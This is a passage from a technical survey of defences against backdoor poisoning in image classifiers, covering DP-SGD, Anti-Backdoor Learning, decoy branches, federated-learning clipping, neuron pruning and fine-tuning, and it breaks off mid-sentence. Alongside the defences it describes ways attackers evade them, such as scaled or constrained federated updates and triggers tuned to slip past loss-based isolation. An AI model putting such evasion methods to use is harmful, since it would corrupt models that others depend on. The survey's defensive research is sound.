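Razmi and colleagues started from a network that could already recognise photographs. Training from scratch with DP-SGD is much harder. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 56.4% at $\varepsilon = 1$. The same paper's new method reaches 82.96%, but it protects only the images, so its guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes labels. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) gives 39.2% as the best private result, at a looser budget of $\varepsilon = 8$. Progress on these collections may not help elsewhere, since *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) found that gains on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to medical images.

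These figures apply to training with a meaningful privacy guarantee. A defender who only wants to stop backdoors can add less noise or none, but accuracy can still fall sharply. When Hong and colleagues clipped gradients to a length of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, without noise, the network lost nearly half its accuracy, while the success rate of their attack with a single poisoned image fell from 50% to 21%. Adding moderate noise gave about the same protection and reduced accuracy by only 15%, which again shows how hard it is to choose settings in advance.

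### Anti-Backdoor Learning

DP-SGD treats all examples alike, so it also reduces accuracy on clean images. A defender could avoid this by singling out the poisoned images. Du and colleagues looked for images with a high loss, because their network, trained with clipped gradients, never learned the backdoor. In ordinary training, however, poisoned images have an unusually low loss because the network learns them first.

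Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and in six the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data. It fell faster when the attack was more successful. A network needs many passes to learn what birds look like in general, but it learns a trigger quickly because the trigger is a single regular pattern that always leads to the same answer.

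Simply throwing out the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Some poisoned images still have a high loss early on, and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so missing a few is enough to leave a backdoor. After about 20 passes, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore splits training into two stages, with a different loss for each:

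$$\mathcal L = \begin{cases}\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right] & \text{early training}\\[4pt] \mathbb E_{(x,y)\in \hat D_c}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in \hat D_b}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right] & \text{later training}\end{cases}$$

In the early stage, training proceeds normally on any example whose loss $\ell$ is above the threshold $\gamma$, which Li and colleagues set at 0.5. If the loss falls below 0.5, training flips its sign and so raises it, a step called gradient ascent. The loss on clean images should then stay near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned images drops so fast that it falls well below the threshold anyway. Once the average loss has settled, the defender moves the 1% of examples with the lowest loss into a suspect set $\hat D_b$ and puts the rest into $\hat D_c$.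 In the later stage, the network learns from $\hat D_c$ as usual and unlearns $\hat D_b$ by gradient ascent.

An isolation rate of 1% is far below a typical poisoning rate, so most of the poisoned images stay in the training data. If 5,000 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and all 500 isolated images are among them, the other 4,500 still teach the model the backdoor during the later stage. But the loss averages each set separately, so the isolated images count in full, while the remaining poisoned images make up only 9% of their set (4,500 of 49,500). If all these images have gradients of similar size, unlearning outweighs learning by 11 to 1. The poisoned images all link the same trigger to the same class, so unlearning that link on 500 of them also removes it for the rest. Even if half the training set were poisoned, unlearning would still outweigh learning by about 2 to 1, and Li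 and colleagues report that isolating 1% was enough in that case.

In the reported tests against ten attacks, models trained with Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) were almost as accurate on clean inputs as models trained on clean data alone, and the attack success rate (ASR) was close to random guessing. The tests omitted data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly shifting and flipping training images, because it weakens the attacks. If the training data contain no poison, ABL makes the model unlearn genuine images, which lowers its accuracy.

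### When the poisoned examples are not learned first

All of this depends on the poisoned images having the lowest loss at the moment of isolation. In the same example, suppose an attacker slows the learning of the poisoned images to match that of the clean ones. Only about 50 of the 500 isolated images are then poisoned. Poisoned images make up 10% of both the isolated set and the remaining set, so unlearning and learning cancel out. If the poisoned images are learned more slowly than the clean ones, the isolated set contains none of them. The network then unlearns 500 easy, clean images and goes on learning the backdoor from all 5,000 poisoned ones.

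Li and colleagues argue that such an attacker gains little, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes the attack weak or requires much more poison. Their measurements partly support this. Two attacks that make images look alike inside the network slowed the learning somewhat, and one of them was clearly weaker than the rest. But an attacker can avoid the lowest 1% without a weak trigger, as long as some clean images are even easier to learn.

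Later tests suggest that existing attacks can get past ABL even when they were not designed to evade it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* compares ABL with several newer methods on CIFAR-10. Against Input-Aware, ABL reduced the ASR only from 95.18% to 94.21%. Input-Aware also trains the network to ignore triggers made for other images, which should take longer than learning a fixed patch. But one of the ten attacks Li and colleagues tested also used per-image triggers, and they found that the network learned it quickly, so the outcome probably depends on details such as the share of mismatched triggers.

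### Second networks, defensive backdoors and decoys

Later methods also rely on backdoors being easy to learn, but don't sort the data by loss. CBD, a causality-inspired method from 2023, first trains a network briefly so that it learns mainly the backdoor. It then trains a second network, aiming to make its internal features statistically unrelated to those of the first. The trigger acts like a confounder, a hidden common factor that produces a misleading link between image and label.

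In PDB, from 2024, the defender plants a second backdoor. The defender adds their own trigger to some trusted images and shifts those images' labels by a known rule. When the model is in use, the defender adds this trigger to every input and reverses the rule on the model's output to get the real answer. If the defender's trigger is stronger, it overrides the attacker's.

The decoy-shortcut method from 2026 adds a small side branch, two or three layers deep, that runs directly from the input to the final classifier. The backdoor should form in this branch, which the defender deletes after training. The side branch and the main network start on equal terms. But in the first few passes, the gradients from poisoned images were over 20 times as large at the side branch's output as at the main network's for BadNets, and over 1,000 times as large for some clean-label attacks. For clean images,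 the ratio stayed at about 1.

This early advantage doesn't last, because the main network learns the backdoor too if training simply continues. The method therefore adds four terms to the loss. Two of them make the branches disagree, in their internal features and in their predictions. The third keeps the side branch on the course it took in the previous pass, and the fourth keeps each branch away from what the other has learned. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two branches, with weights

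$$w_o = \frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)}, \qquad w_h = 1 - w_o$$

Here $P_o$ and $P_h$ are the predictions of the main network and the side branch, and $E$ is their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The less certain branch gets the larger weight, so the main network can still learn easy clean images that the side branch learned first.

The next table gives the ASR in per cent for a standard network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. It also gives clean accuracy, averaged over all ten attacks tested.

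| Attack | No defence | ABL | CBD | PDB | Decoy shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.70 | 2.13 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Blended | 99.76 | 7.04 | 15.27 | 1.66 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | 95.84 | 19.93 | 79.71 | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| Input-Aware | 95.18 | 94.21 | 33.84 | 2.27 | 0.76 |
| Label-Consistent | 94.73 | 2.68 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 0.74 |
| Narcissus | 99.36 | 41.73 | 24.83 | 1.85 | 0.27 |
| *Mean clean accuracy* | 94.50 | 83.65 | 84.67 | 81.70 | 93.44 |

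These numbers come from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, which proposes the decoy method and includes its own runs of the competing methods. PDB was nearly as reliable as the decoy method but lost about 13 points of accuracy. It lost only about 2 points on a closely related network, so the larger loss may be due to settings. PDB also used a tenth of the training data as trusted samples, while the decoy method needs none. On a smaller network, training took 1,332 seconds with the decoy method, compared with 1,052 for ordinary training, 2,159 for CBD and 3,360 for PDB.

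The decoy works well only within a narrow range of designs. With two layers in the side branch of the smaller network, the ASR was 1.33% for WaNet and 1.06% for Input-Aware. With one layer it was 81.71% and 86.34%, and with three layers 80.41% and 65.16%. A branch that is too small cannot capture a complicated trigger, while one that is too large becomes confident so quickly that the weighting passes the poisoned images on to the main network. Removing any one of the four loss terms also raised the ASR for WaNet above 80%. The paper gives a rule for matching the side branch to the network and suggests adjusting it when new attacks appear, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell that an adjustment is needed.

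### Testing the decoy against an attacker who knows about it

The same paper includes three adaptive attacks. In each, the attacker has the clean data and knows the network's design, but cannot interfere once the victim starts training. While training a substitute network, the attacker adjusts a faint change to each poisoned image, of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The attacks differ in what this change is for.

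| Aim of the change to the poisoned images | ASR before the defence | ASR with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the network uncertain about them, so that it learns them slowly | 99.99% | 0% |
| Make them hard for the side branch to learn | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Make their internal features look like those of clean images | 80.84% | 1.90% |

The slow-learning attack in the first row targets the premise that the decoy shares with ABL, and the decoy appears to withstand it easily. But the figures before the defence seem to come from the attacker's substitute network, which trained together with the changing images, while the defended network started from new random weights. The designers attribute the low ASR to the optimised triggers transferring poorly from one network to another. If so, the same images might also have failed against a network trained in the ordinary way, with no defence, and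 a fair test would need that network's ASR. In the second test, the side branch of the defended network again learned the poisoned images first, so the attack had not achieved its aim on that network.

A stronger attacker would include the whole defence in the substitute's training and restart that training many times, so that the changes work on any new network. An easier attack, suggested by the ablation results, would be to look for a trigger that is slightly too complicated for the side branch, as WaNet and Input-Aware were for the one-layer version.

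### Training shared between many clients

In federated learning, many clients train one model through a central server that never sees their data. *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common form, in which clients hold the same kind of records about different people, as a group of banks might about their customers. In each round, the server sends the current model to a selection of clients. Each client trains it on local data and sends back an update, and the server averages the updates into a new model. An attacker who controls one client can poison its data or change its update directly, and the other participants cannot see how that client trained.

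Without protection, a single client can do great damage. Averaging shrinks each client's update, but an attacker can compensate by scaling its update up before sending it. Suppose there are 100 clients and an attacker wants to move the weights by a distance of 5. The attacker multiplies its update by 100 and sends one of length 500. Averaging divides this by 100, so the shared model moves by the full 5 in a single round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this attack in 2018 and called it model replacement.

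The obvious answer is to clip again, this time for each client. Sun and colleagues proposed this in 2019, together with a little noise. If client $i$ sends the update $\Delta_i$, the server computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_i\rVert_2/C\right)} + \mathcal N(0,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

This is nearly the DP-SGD rule, applied to a whole client instead of a single example. With $C = 5$, the attacker in the invented case can now move the model by at most 0.05 per round.

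FLAME, from 2022, adds a filter. The server groups the updates by direction and discards those that fall outside the main group. It then clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. The median falls as training goes on and honest updates get shorter, so nobody has to choose a clipping limit in advance. Filtering is harder when honest clients have very different data, because an honest client with unusual data may also send an unusual update.

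An attacker can work within such limits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues already described a version of their attack that adds a penalty to the attacker's own training for anything a detector might flag, such as distance from the current model. The attacker then scales the update only as far as the server permits. Each round contributes little, but the contributions can add up. At 0.05 per round, the attacker in the invented case covers a distance of 5 in 100 rounds, as long as nothing pushes the model back. Honest clients' updates are unlikely to do so, because those clients have no triggered images. An attacker who controls several clients covers the distance in fewer rounds, just as several poisoned records got past clipping in the tests by Hong and colleagues.

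Hongyi Wang and colleagues (2020) designed an attack that honest clients' updates are even less likely to undo. The attacker mislabels a rare kind of genuine input instead of adding an artificial trigger. For example, the model learns to classify aeroplanes in one airline's colours as trucks. Few honest clients have such pictures, so hardly any updates correct the mistake. During local training, the attacker repeatedly moves the weights back to within the permitted distance of the shared model, so clipping leaves the finished update unchanged. The update's direction can also resemble that of honest updates, because the attacker trains on ordinary data as well. A stricter filter would catch more of these updates, but it would also exclude honest clients with rare data, so the shared model would learn less about the inputs that this attack exploits.

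## Finding and pruning the backdoor's neurons, from 2021

Someone who receives a finished model can repair it but can't change how it was trained. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, but the backdoor often lies in other neurons. Later pruning methods are still based on the assumption that a small part of the network carries the backdoor, but they use different ways to find it.

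In a convolutional network, these methods prune channels, which many papers call neurons. A channel is the output of one filter, a small block of weights that slides over the image or the previous layer's output and measures how strongly each spot matches a particular pattern.

### How much a channel responds to the trigger

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced a measure of how closely a channel is tied to the backdoor, called trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel $k$ of layer $l$,

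$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(T(x))\right\rVert_2$$

where $D$ is a set of test images, $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's output for image $x$, and $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added. TAC is therefore the average distance by which the trigger moves the channel's output. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels in some layers had a far higher TAC than the rest.

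Xu and Koffas later plotted TAC for 512 neurons under many attacks, including some that hide the trigger from people and others that make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. The values were still well above those of a clean network, and some neurons still stood out. In DFBA, an extreme case, the attacker edits the weights directly to build a path of one neuron per layer up to the output layer. Each of the three main pruning methods described below cut DFBA's ASR from 100% to under 10%.

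A defender can't calculate TAC because the formula requires the trigger. Neural Cleanse ranked neurons in a similar way using the trigger it had recovered, and pruned the wrong ones when that trigger differed from the real one. TAC is useful for studying backdoors whose trigger is known, but a defence needs a substitute it can compute from the weights or from clean images.

### Perturbing the weights: Adversarial Neuron Pruning

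Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a way to activate a backdoor without its trigger. They multiply each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, using gradients to find the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ that most increase the loss on clean images. With the same $\epsilon$, backdoored networks misclassified more images than a clean one, mostly as the attacker's target class.

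For example, a neuron might have weighted inputs that add up to 2.0 on a clean image and a bias of −2.2. The total is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the perturbation can raise the sum of the weighted inputs to 2.8 and the bias to −1.32. The total is then 1.48, and the neuron is active even though the image has no trigger. If the neuron belongs to the backdoor, its activity pushes the prediction towards the target class, so activating it is an efficient way to cause mistakes.

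Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for a set of neurons to remove so that such perturbations no longer do much damage. It gives every neuron a mask $m$ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\left[\alpha\,\mathcal L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss on the clean set, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term preserves clean accuracy, and the second favours removing neurons that a perturbation can exploit. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, a perturbation can scale a neuron's weights to 1.4 times their normal values if $m = 1$, but to only 0.4 times if $m = 0$. When Wu and Wang left out the second term, no mask came close to zero.

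The search alternates between one gradient step that worsens the perturbation and one that improves the masks, for 2,000 rounds. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output and would cancel the perturbation, so ANP perturbs the rescaling instead. A standard ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn and a small clean set is enough. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP reduced the ASR of five of six attacks to below 1%, and that of the sixth, Label-Consistent, to 3.98%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points on average. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate lowered the ASR almost as much but reduced clean accuracy by 7.04 points.

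Finally, ANP removes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. Wu and Wang chose 0.2 after testing four network designs with a BadNets backdoor. In these tests, any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 gave high accuracy and a low ASR. Pruning the same share of neurons in every network did not work as well, because ResNet-18 lost its backdoor only after more than 5% of its neurons were removed, which was already too much for the small network MobileNet-V2.

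They suggest that a defender tune the settings on a known attack and reuse them on an unknown model. This worked for them, but the strength of the perturbation matters. Against Blended with $\epsilon = 0.1$, one gradient step per round left an ASR of 65.19% and ten steps left 0.90%. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, one step left 0.46% and ten steps left 31.34%. A weak perturbation doesn't expose the backdoor's neurons, and a very strong one makes too many neurons look suspicious to tell which belong to the backdoor.

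The threshold also affects ANP's results in comparisons. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, point out that BackdoorBench chooses ANP's threshold using attack success on the test set, which a real defender can't measure. They ran ANP on networks trained with too few poisoned images to form a backdoor, so any loss of accuracy was a side effect of ANP. With BackdoorBench's choice of threshold, the loss was 2.49 points in the BadNets setting and 1.78 in the WaNet setting. With a rule that ignored attack success, it rose to 6.44 and 6.79 points.

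### Sensitivity from the weights alone: Channel Lipschitzness Pruning

A trigger is a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output, so some channels must be unusually sensitive to their input. Zheng and colleagues estimate this sensitivity without running a single image. They use the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that caused it. For a channel in layer $l$, it can't exceed

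$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert\,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

The product covers all earlier layers, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch any input. The term $\lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert$ is the same quantity for the channel's own weights. The bound assumes an activation function that never enlarges the difference between two inputs, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

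All channels in a layer share the same product, so comparing them requires only their own weights. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues fold batch normalisation into the filter, rearrange the filter's weights into a matrix $W_k$ and take its largest singular value, $\sigma(W_k)$. This is an approximation, since the exact value for a convolution is expensive to compute. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) then removes every channel for which

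$$\sigma(W_k) > \mu + u\,s$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values within the layer, and $u$ is the only setting.

Take an invented layer with eight channels:

| Channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(W_k)$ | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.67. With $u = 2$, the cut-off is 1.25 + 2 × 0.67, or 2.59, and CLP removes channel 8. If channel 1 also had a value of 3.0, the mean would rise to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 0.87. The cut-off would then be 3.25, and CLP would keep both channels.

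The rule works poorly on layers this small. Among eight values, none can be more than $\sqrt 7$ (about 2.65) standard deviations above the mean, so the usual setting of $u = 3$ could never remove anything. ResNet-18's layers have 64 to 512 channels, so a single outlier can lie much further from the mean and a second one hardly moves the cut-off, though a backdoor spread over a large share of a layer would still raise it.

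Zheng and colleagues found that channels with a high bound usually also had a high TAC. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP with $u = 3$ reduced the ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, CLP with $u = 5$ reduced the ASR to 1.89%. CLP took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the methods that need data took 12 to 26 seconds on a GPU.

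The best value of $u$ depends on the network. Values between 3 and 4 worked reasonably well across the designs tested, but VGG-16 did best at about 9, a value that would be useless on the others. CLP uses no data, so a defender can't check the choice of $u$ against clean accuracy, as they could with fine-pruning.

### Unlearning and recovery: Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, damage the network on purpose to see what is left. Their method, RNP, has three steps:

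1. **Unlearn.** Raise the loss on a clean set by gradient ascent on all the weights, until the network does no better than guessing. This mainly destroys what the network knows about ordinary images. The backdoor largely survives, and the damaged network tends to assign every clean image to the attacker's target class.
2. **Recover.** Freeze the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and give each filter a mask. Starting with all masks at 1, lower the loss on the same clean images by changing only the masks:

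$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\big(f_{m\odot\hat\theta}(x),\,y\big)\right]$$

3. **Prune.** Go back to the original network and remove the filters whose masks ended up low.

The recovery step must be coarser than the unlearning step, because if it could change individual weights, it would simply reverse the unlearning and reveal nothing. Li and colleagues explain that the coarser recovery has to reuse the backdoor's neurons to make up for the lost clean features. The formula also suggests a simpler reason. The masks can only turn filters down, and in a network that assigns everything to the target class, the filters worth turning down are those that push predictions toward that class.

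With 500 clean images, RNP reduced the average ASR of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.34% to 5.03%, compared with 14.25% for ANP. It also removed fewer neurons, for example 41 instead of 94 for BadNets. The two methods differed most on an attack that makes triggered images have the same internal features as clean ones, where ANP left an ASR of 74.75% and RNP 1.80%. ANP did better against Input-Aware, leaving an ASR of 9.20% compared with 15.24% for RNP.

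More clean data can make RNP perform worse. When the clean set grew to 5,000 images, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for some attacks with complex triggers, possibly because longer unlearning also exposed ordinary neurons. Li and colleagues also report that RNP prunes inaccurately when the poisoning rate is 1% or less, and that it loses too much accuracy on compact networks such as EfficientNet.

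They also built two adaptive attacks. The first trains the backdoored network to match the activations of a clean one, and RNP reduced its ASR to 13.22%. In the second, the attacker runs RNP, perturbs the neurons it identifies and fine-tunes the network. RNP still cut the ASR from 73.36% to 18.09%, while ANP cut it only to 54.01%. The second attack had already weakened its own backdoor and lowered clean accuracy to 88.56%, so it was not a very demanding test. A stronger attacker would repeat the cycle, retraining on poisoned data each time, until RNP no longer found the backdoor.

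### Keeping the critical neurons: CL-Guard

A defender can identify the neurons that ordinary predictions depend on and suppress the rest, instead of searching for the backdoor's neurons. *CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) takes this approach. It traces each prediction on a clean image back through the network and scores every neuron by its contribution. The top quarter of each layer counts as important for that image and the next quarter as secondary. CL-Guard then combines these grades over the images of each class and over all classes.

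CL-Guard usually identifies about 30% of neurons as important. It adds randomly chosen secondary neurons until it has 60% of the network, tries several selections and keeps the most accurate. It then retrains this part on clean images with the other neurons switched off. Because this lowers accuracy, a second stage trains two versions of the network together, one sparse and one with all its weights. The two share most of their weights and are trained to match each other's predictions, and useful weights from the full version gradually move into the sparse one.

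With 5,000 clean images, CL-Guard reduced the average ASR of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 to 2.58%, and none stayed above 8%. Average clean accuracy was 92.48%. On Tiny ImageNet, CL-Guard reduced the average ASR of nine attacks to 2.11%, compared with 25.63% for the best of five competing defences, but it also lowered clean accuracy from about 57% to 52.54%.

Xiao and colleagues argue that CL-Guard should withstand adaptive attacks because it relies on how neurons contribute to predictions rather than on assumptions about the trigger. But the attacks in their results are all older than the defence, so these tests can't support the claim. An attacker could try to give the backdoor's neurons a real role in classifying clean images, much as the pruning-aware attack of 2018 did, and so place them in the critical set. Xiao and colleagues accept that some backdoor neurons may end up in the critical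 set and rely on the retraining to weaken them.

### What each method needs and where it fails

The next table compares the first three methods by ASR, in per cent, on the CIFAR-10 networks that Xu and Koffas also used to test fine-pruning. Adap-Blend, in the last row, is a version of Blended that leaves some triggered training images with their true labels and uses a stronger trigger after training. Its designers aimed it at defences that separate clean from triggered images by their internal features, not at these three methods, so it counts here as a fixed attack.

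| Attack | No defence | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 1.06 | 49.02 | 13.82 |
| Blended | 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 57.98 |
| WaNet | 99.37 | 0.49 | 2.12 | 3.17 |
| Input-Aware | 97.10 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Label-Consistent | 100 | 24.43 | 0.38 | 33.60 |
| Narcissus | 99.64 | 49.18 | 97.82 | 94.59 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.67 | 67.73 | 99.62 | 1.56 |

For every attack except Narcissus, at least one method brought the ASR below 2%, but that method varied between attacks, and a defender can't tell which has worked. Running all three might help, but the accuracy losses could add up. RNP alone reduced clean accuracy from 92.74% to 78.63% on the Adap-Blend network. Narcissus may be hard to prune because its trigger resembles features of the target class, so the network can recognise it with neurons it already uses for ordinary images.

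Each method needs different things from the defender:

| Method | Clean images in its main CIFAR-10 tests | Main settings | Failures without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 500 | Perturbation strength and mask threshold | Adap-Blend; BadNets that turns each class into the next (86.22%) |
| CLP | None | Cut-off $u$, which varies with the network | Narcissus and Adap-Blend; several attacks on larger images |
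| RNP | 500 | When to stop unlearning and how much accuracy to give up | Narcissus and Blended; low poisoning rates; EfficientNet |
| CL-Guard | 5,000 | Share of neurons and weights to keep | None in its own CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet tests |

CLP did much worse on larger images than in its original tests. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Xu and Koffas found that it left an ASR of 99.78% for WaNet and 84.49% for Input-Aware, while Zheng and colleagues had reported 1.57% and 8.70% on Tiny ImageNet. ANP's results vary even on one dataset. Four of the papers discussed here report an ASR below 6% after ANP on an ordinary BadNets backdoor in CIFAR-10, but Xiao and colleagues report 86.20%. They used a slightly different network and BackdoorBench's default settings, and the settings are the most likely cause of such a large gap.

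*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of pruning methods, covering 288 combinations of eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates. It also tests its own method, IMS, which learns a mask together with its inverse. The inverse removes neurons the network needs for clean images and keeps the backdoor's neurons, which helps IMS find input changes that act like the trigger. IMS then trains the mask to make the network resist those changes. The table gives the median ASR in per cent.

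| Clean images per class | Fine-pruning | ANP | RNP | IMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5 | 51.4 | 71.1 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 25.2 | 80.6 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

Fine-pruning, the oldest method, beat both ANP and RNP at every size of clean set. ANP and RNP had a median accuracy loss of zero, so they probably pruned too little in many cases. Half of the 288 combinations used a poisoning rate of 1% or an EfficientNet, the conditions where Li and colleagues had said RNP struggles. IMS removed far more of the backdoors, but it reduced clean accuracy by a median of 17.3% with two images per class and 6.5% with 100.

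All these tests used convolutional networks. Vision transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, have no comparable channels in their main layers. Dunnett and colleagues adapted IMS to mask positions in those lists and tried it on road signs. The median ASR stayed below 7% for BadNets and was practically zero for BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. For Input-Aware, the median ASR was at least 67%, even with 100 clean images per class.

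## Retraining the weights on a small clean set, from 2021

ANP, CLP and RNP switch neurons off and leave the other weights unchanged. A defender can instead keep every neuron and retrain the weights on the clean set. Plain fine-tuning is the simplest way to do this, but it removes only some backdoors and hardly weakens others. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several changes to it.

### Why plain fine-tuning often fails

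Training changes a network most where it makes mistakes, and a backdoored network makes few mistakes on clean images. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. Its gradient with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$. A backdoored network might assign "truck" a probability of 0.999 on a clean picture of a truck, so the gradient is only 0.001. If the same picture had the trigger, the probability of "truck" would be close to zero and the gradient close to 1. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the clean set contains no images with it that would produce this large gradient.

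Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested fine-tuning on a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor. After 100 passes over 2,500 clean images, the attack success rate (ASR) had only fallen from 97.71% to 82.22%. The gradients for the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer were tiny, and they were no larger for neurons with a high trigger-activated change (TAC) than for the others, so fine-tuning hardly changed the backdoor's weights.

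Fine-tuning can also fail when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. At rates of 10% or more, fine-tuning removed BadNets and Blended backdoors, and retraining only the final layer worked better still. Both methods failed at rates of 5% or less. With 1% of the data poisoned, BadNets still had an attack success rate of 99.83% after fine-tuning.

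They attribute this to the network's features, the numbers that the final layer turns into class scores. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the features of triggered images were well apart from those of real target-class images, so a small change to the final layer could separate the two. At 1%, the features of the two groups were mixed together, and the final layer could not separate triggered trucks from birds.

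The poisoning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had been backdoored at a poisoning rate of 10%, and the backdoor survived. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025) also used a rate of 10%, on road signs, and found that the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 100% for the Blended attack but only 0.29% for WaNet.

### Learning from a fine-tuned teacher: NAD

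Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use the fine-tuned network as a guide instead of as the finished product. Their method, NAD, has two steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on the clean set. This copy is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from then on.
2. Train the original backdoored network, the student, on the same clean images, with an extra loss for differing from the teacher in which parts of an image activate it.

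An attention map describes where a layer is active. If $F_i$ is the grid of outputs from channel $i$, the map is $A(F)=\sum_i |F_i|^2$, which has one number for each position in the grid. Squaring gives strong activations more weight. The student minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\big(f_S(x),y\big)+\beta\sum_{l}\left\lVert \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\lVert A(F_T^l)\rVert_2}-\frac{A(F_S^l)}{\lVert A(F_S^l)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2\right]$$

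where $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student, $l$ runs over three points in the network, and $\beta$ sets how much the maps count. Dividing each map by its length means that only its pattern matters, not its overall strength.

With 5% of the training data as the clean set, NAD reduced the average ASR of six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%. Fine-tuning alone, which produces the teacher, left it at 37.36%. It isn't clear why the student keeps less of the backdoor than its teacher when both train on the same clean images. Li and colleagues suggest that matching the attention maps aligns the neurons that respond to the trigger with ordinary ones. They chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do.

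NAD did worse in other researchers' tests. Zhu and colleagues measured an average ASR of 23.69% over ten attacks, and more than 70% for two of them. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) also found that NAD left part of the backdoor in place. Their paper, *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, proposes a successor that matches the relations among the attention maps as well as the maps themselves.

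Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested NAD on road signs in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, and it reduced clean accuracy from about 97% to below 50% in every test. They attribute the drop to the random flipping of images during NAD's retraining. Flipping is harmless for photographs of trucks and birds, but it can change the meaning of a road sign.

### One perturbation for all images: I-BAU

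Zeng and colleagues' own method, I-BAU, searches for something that acts like the trigger and trains the network to resist it. It solves

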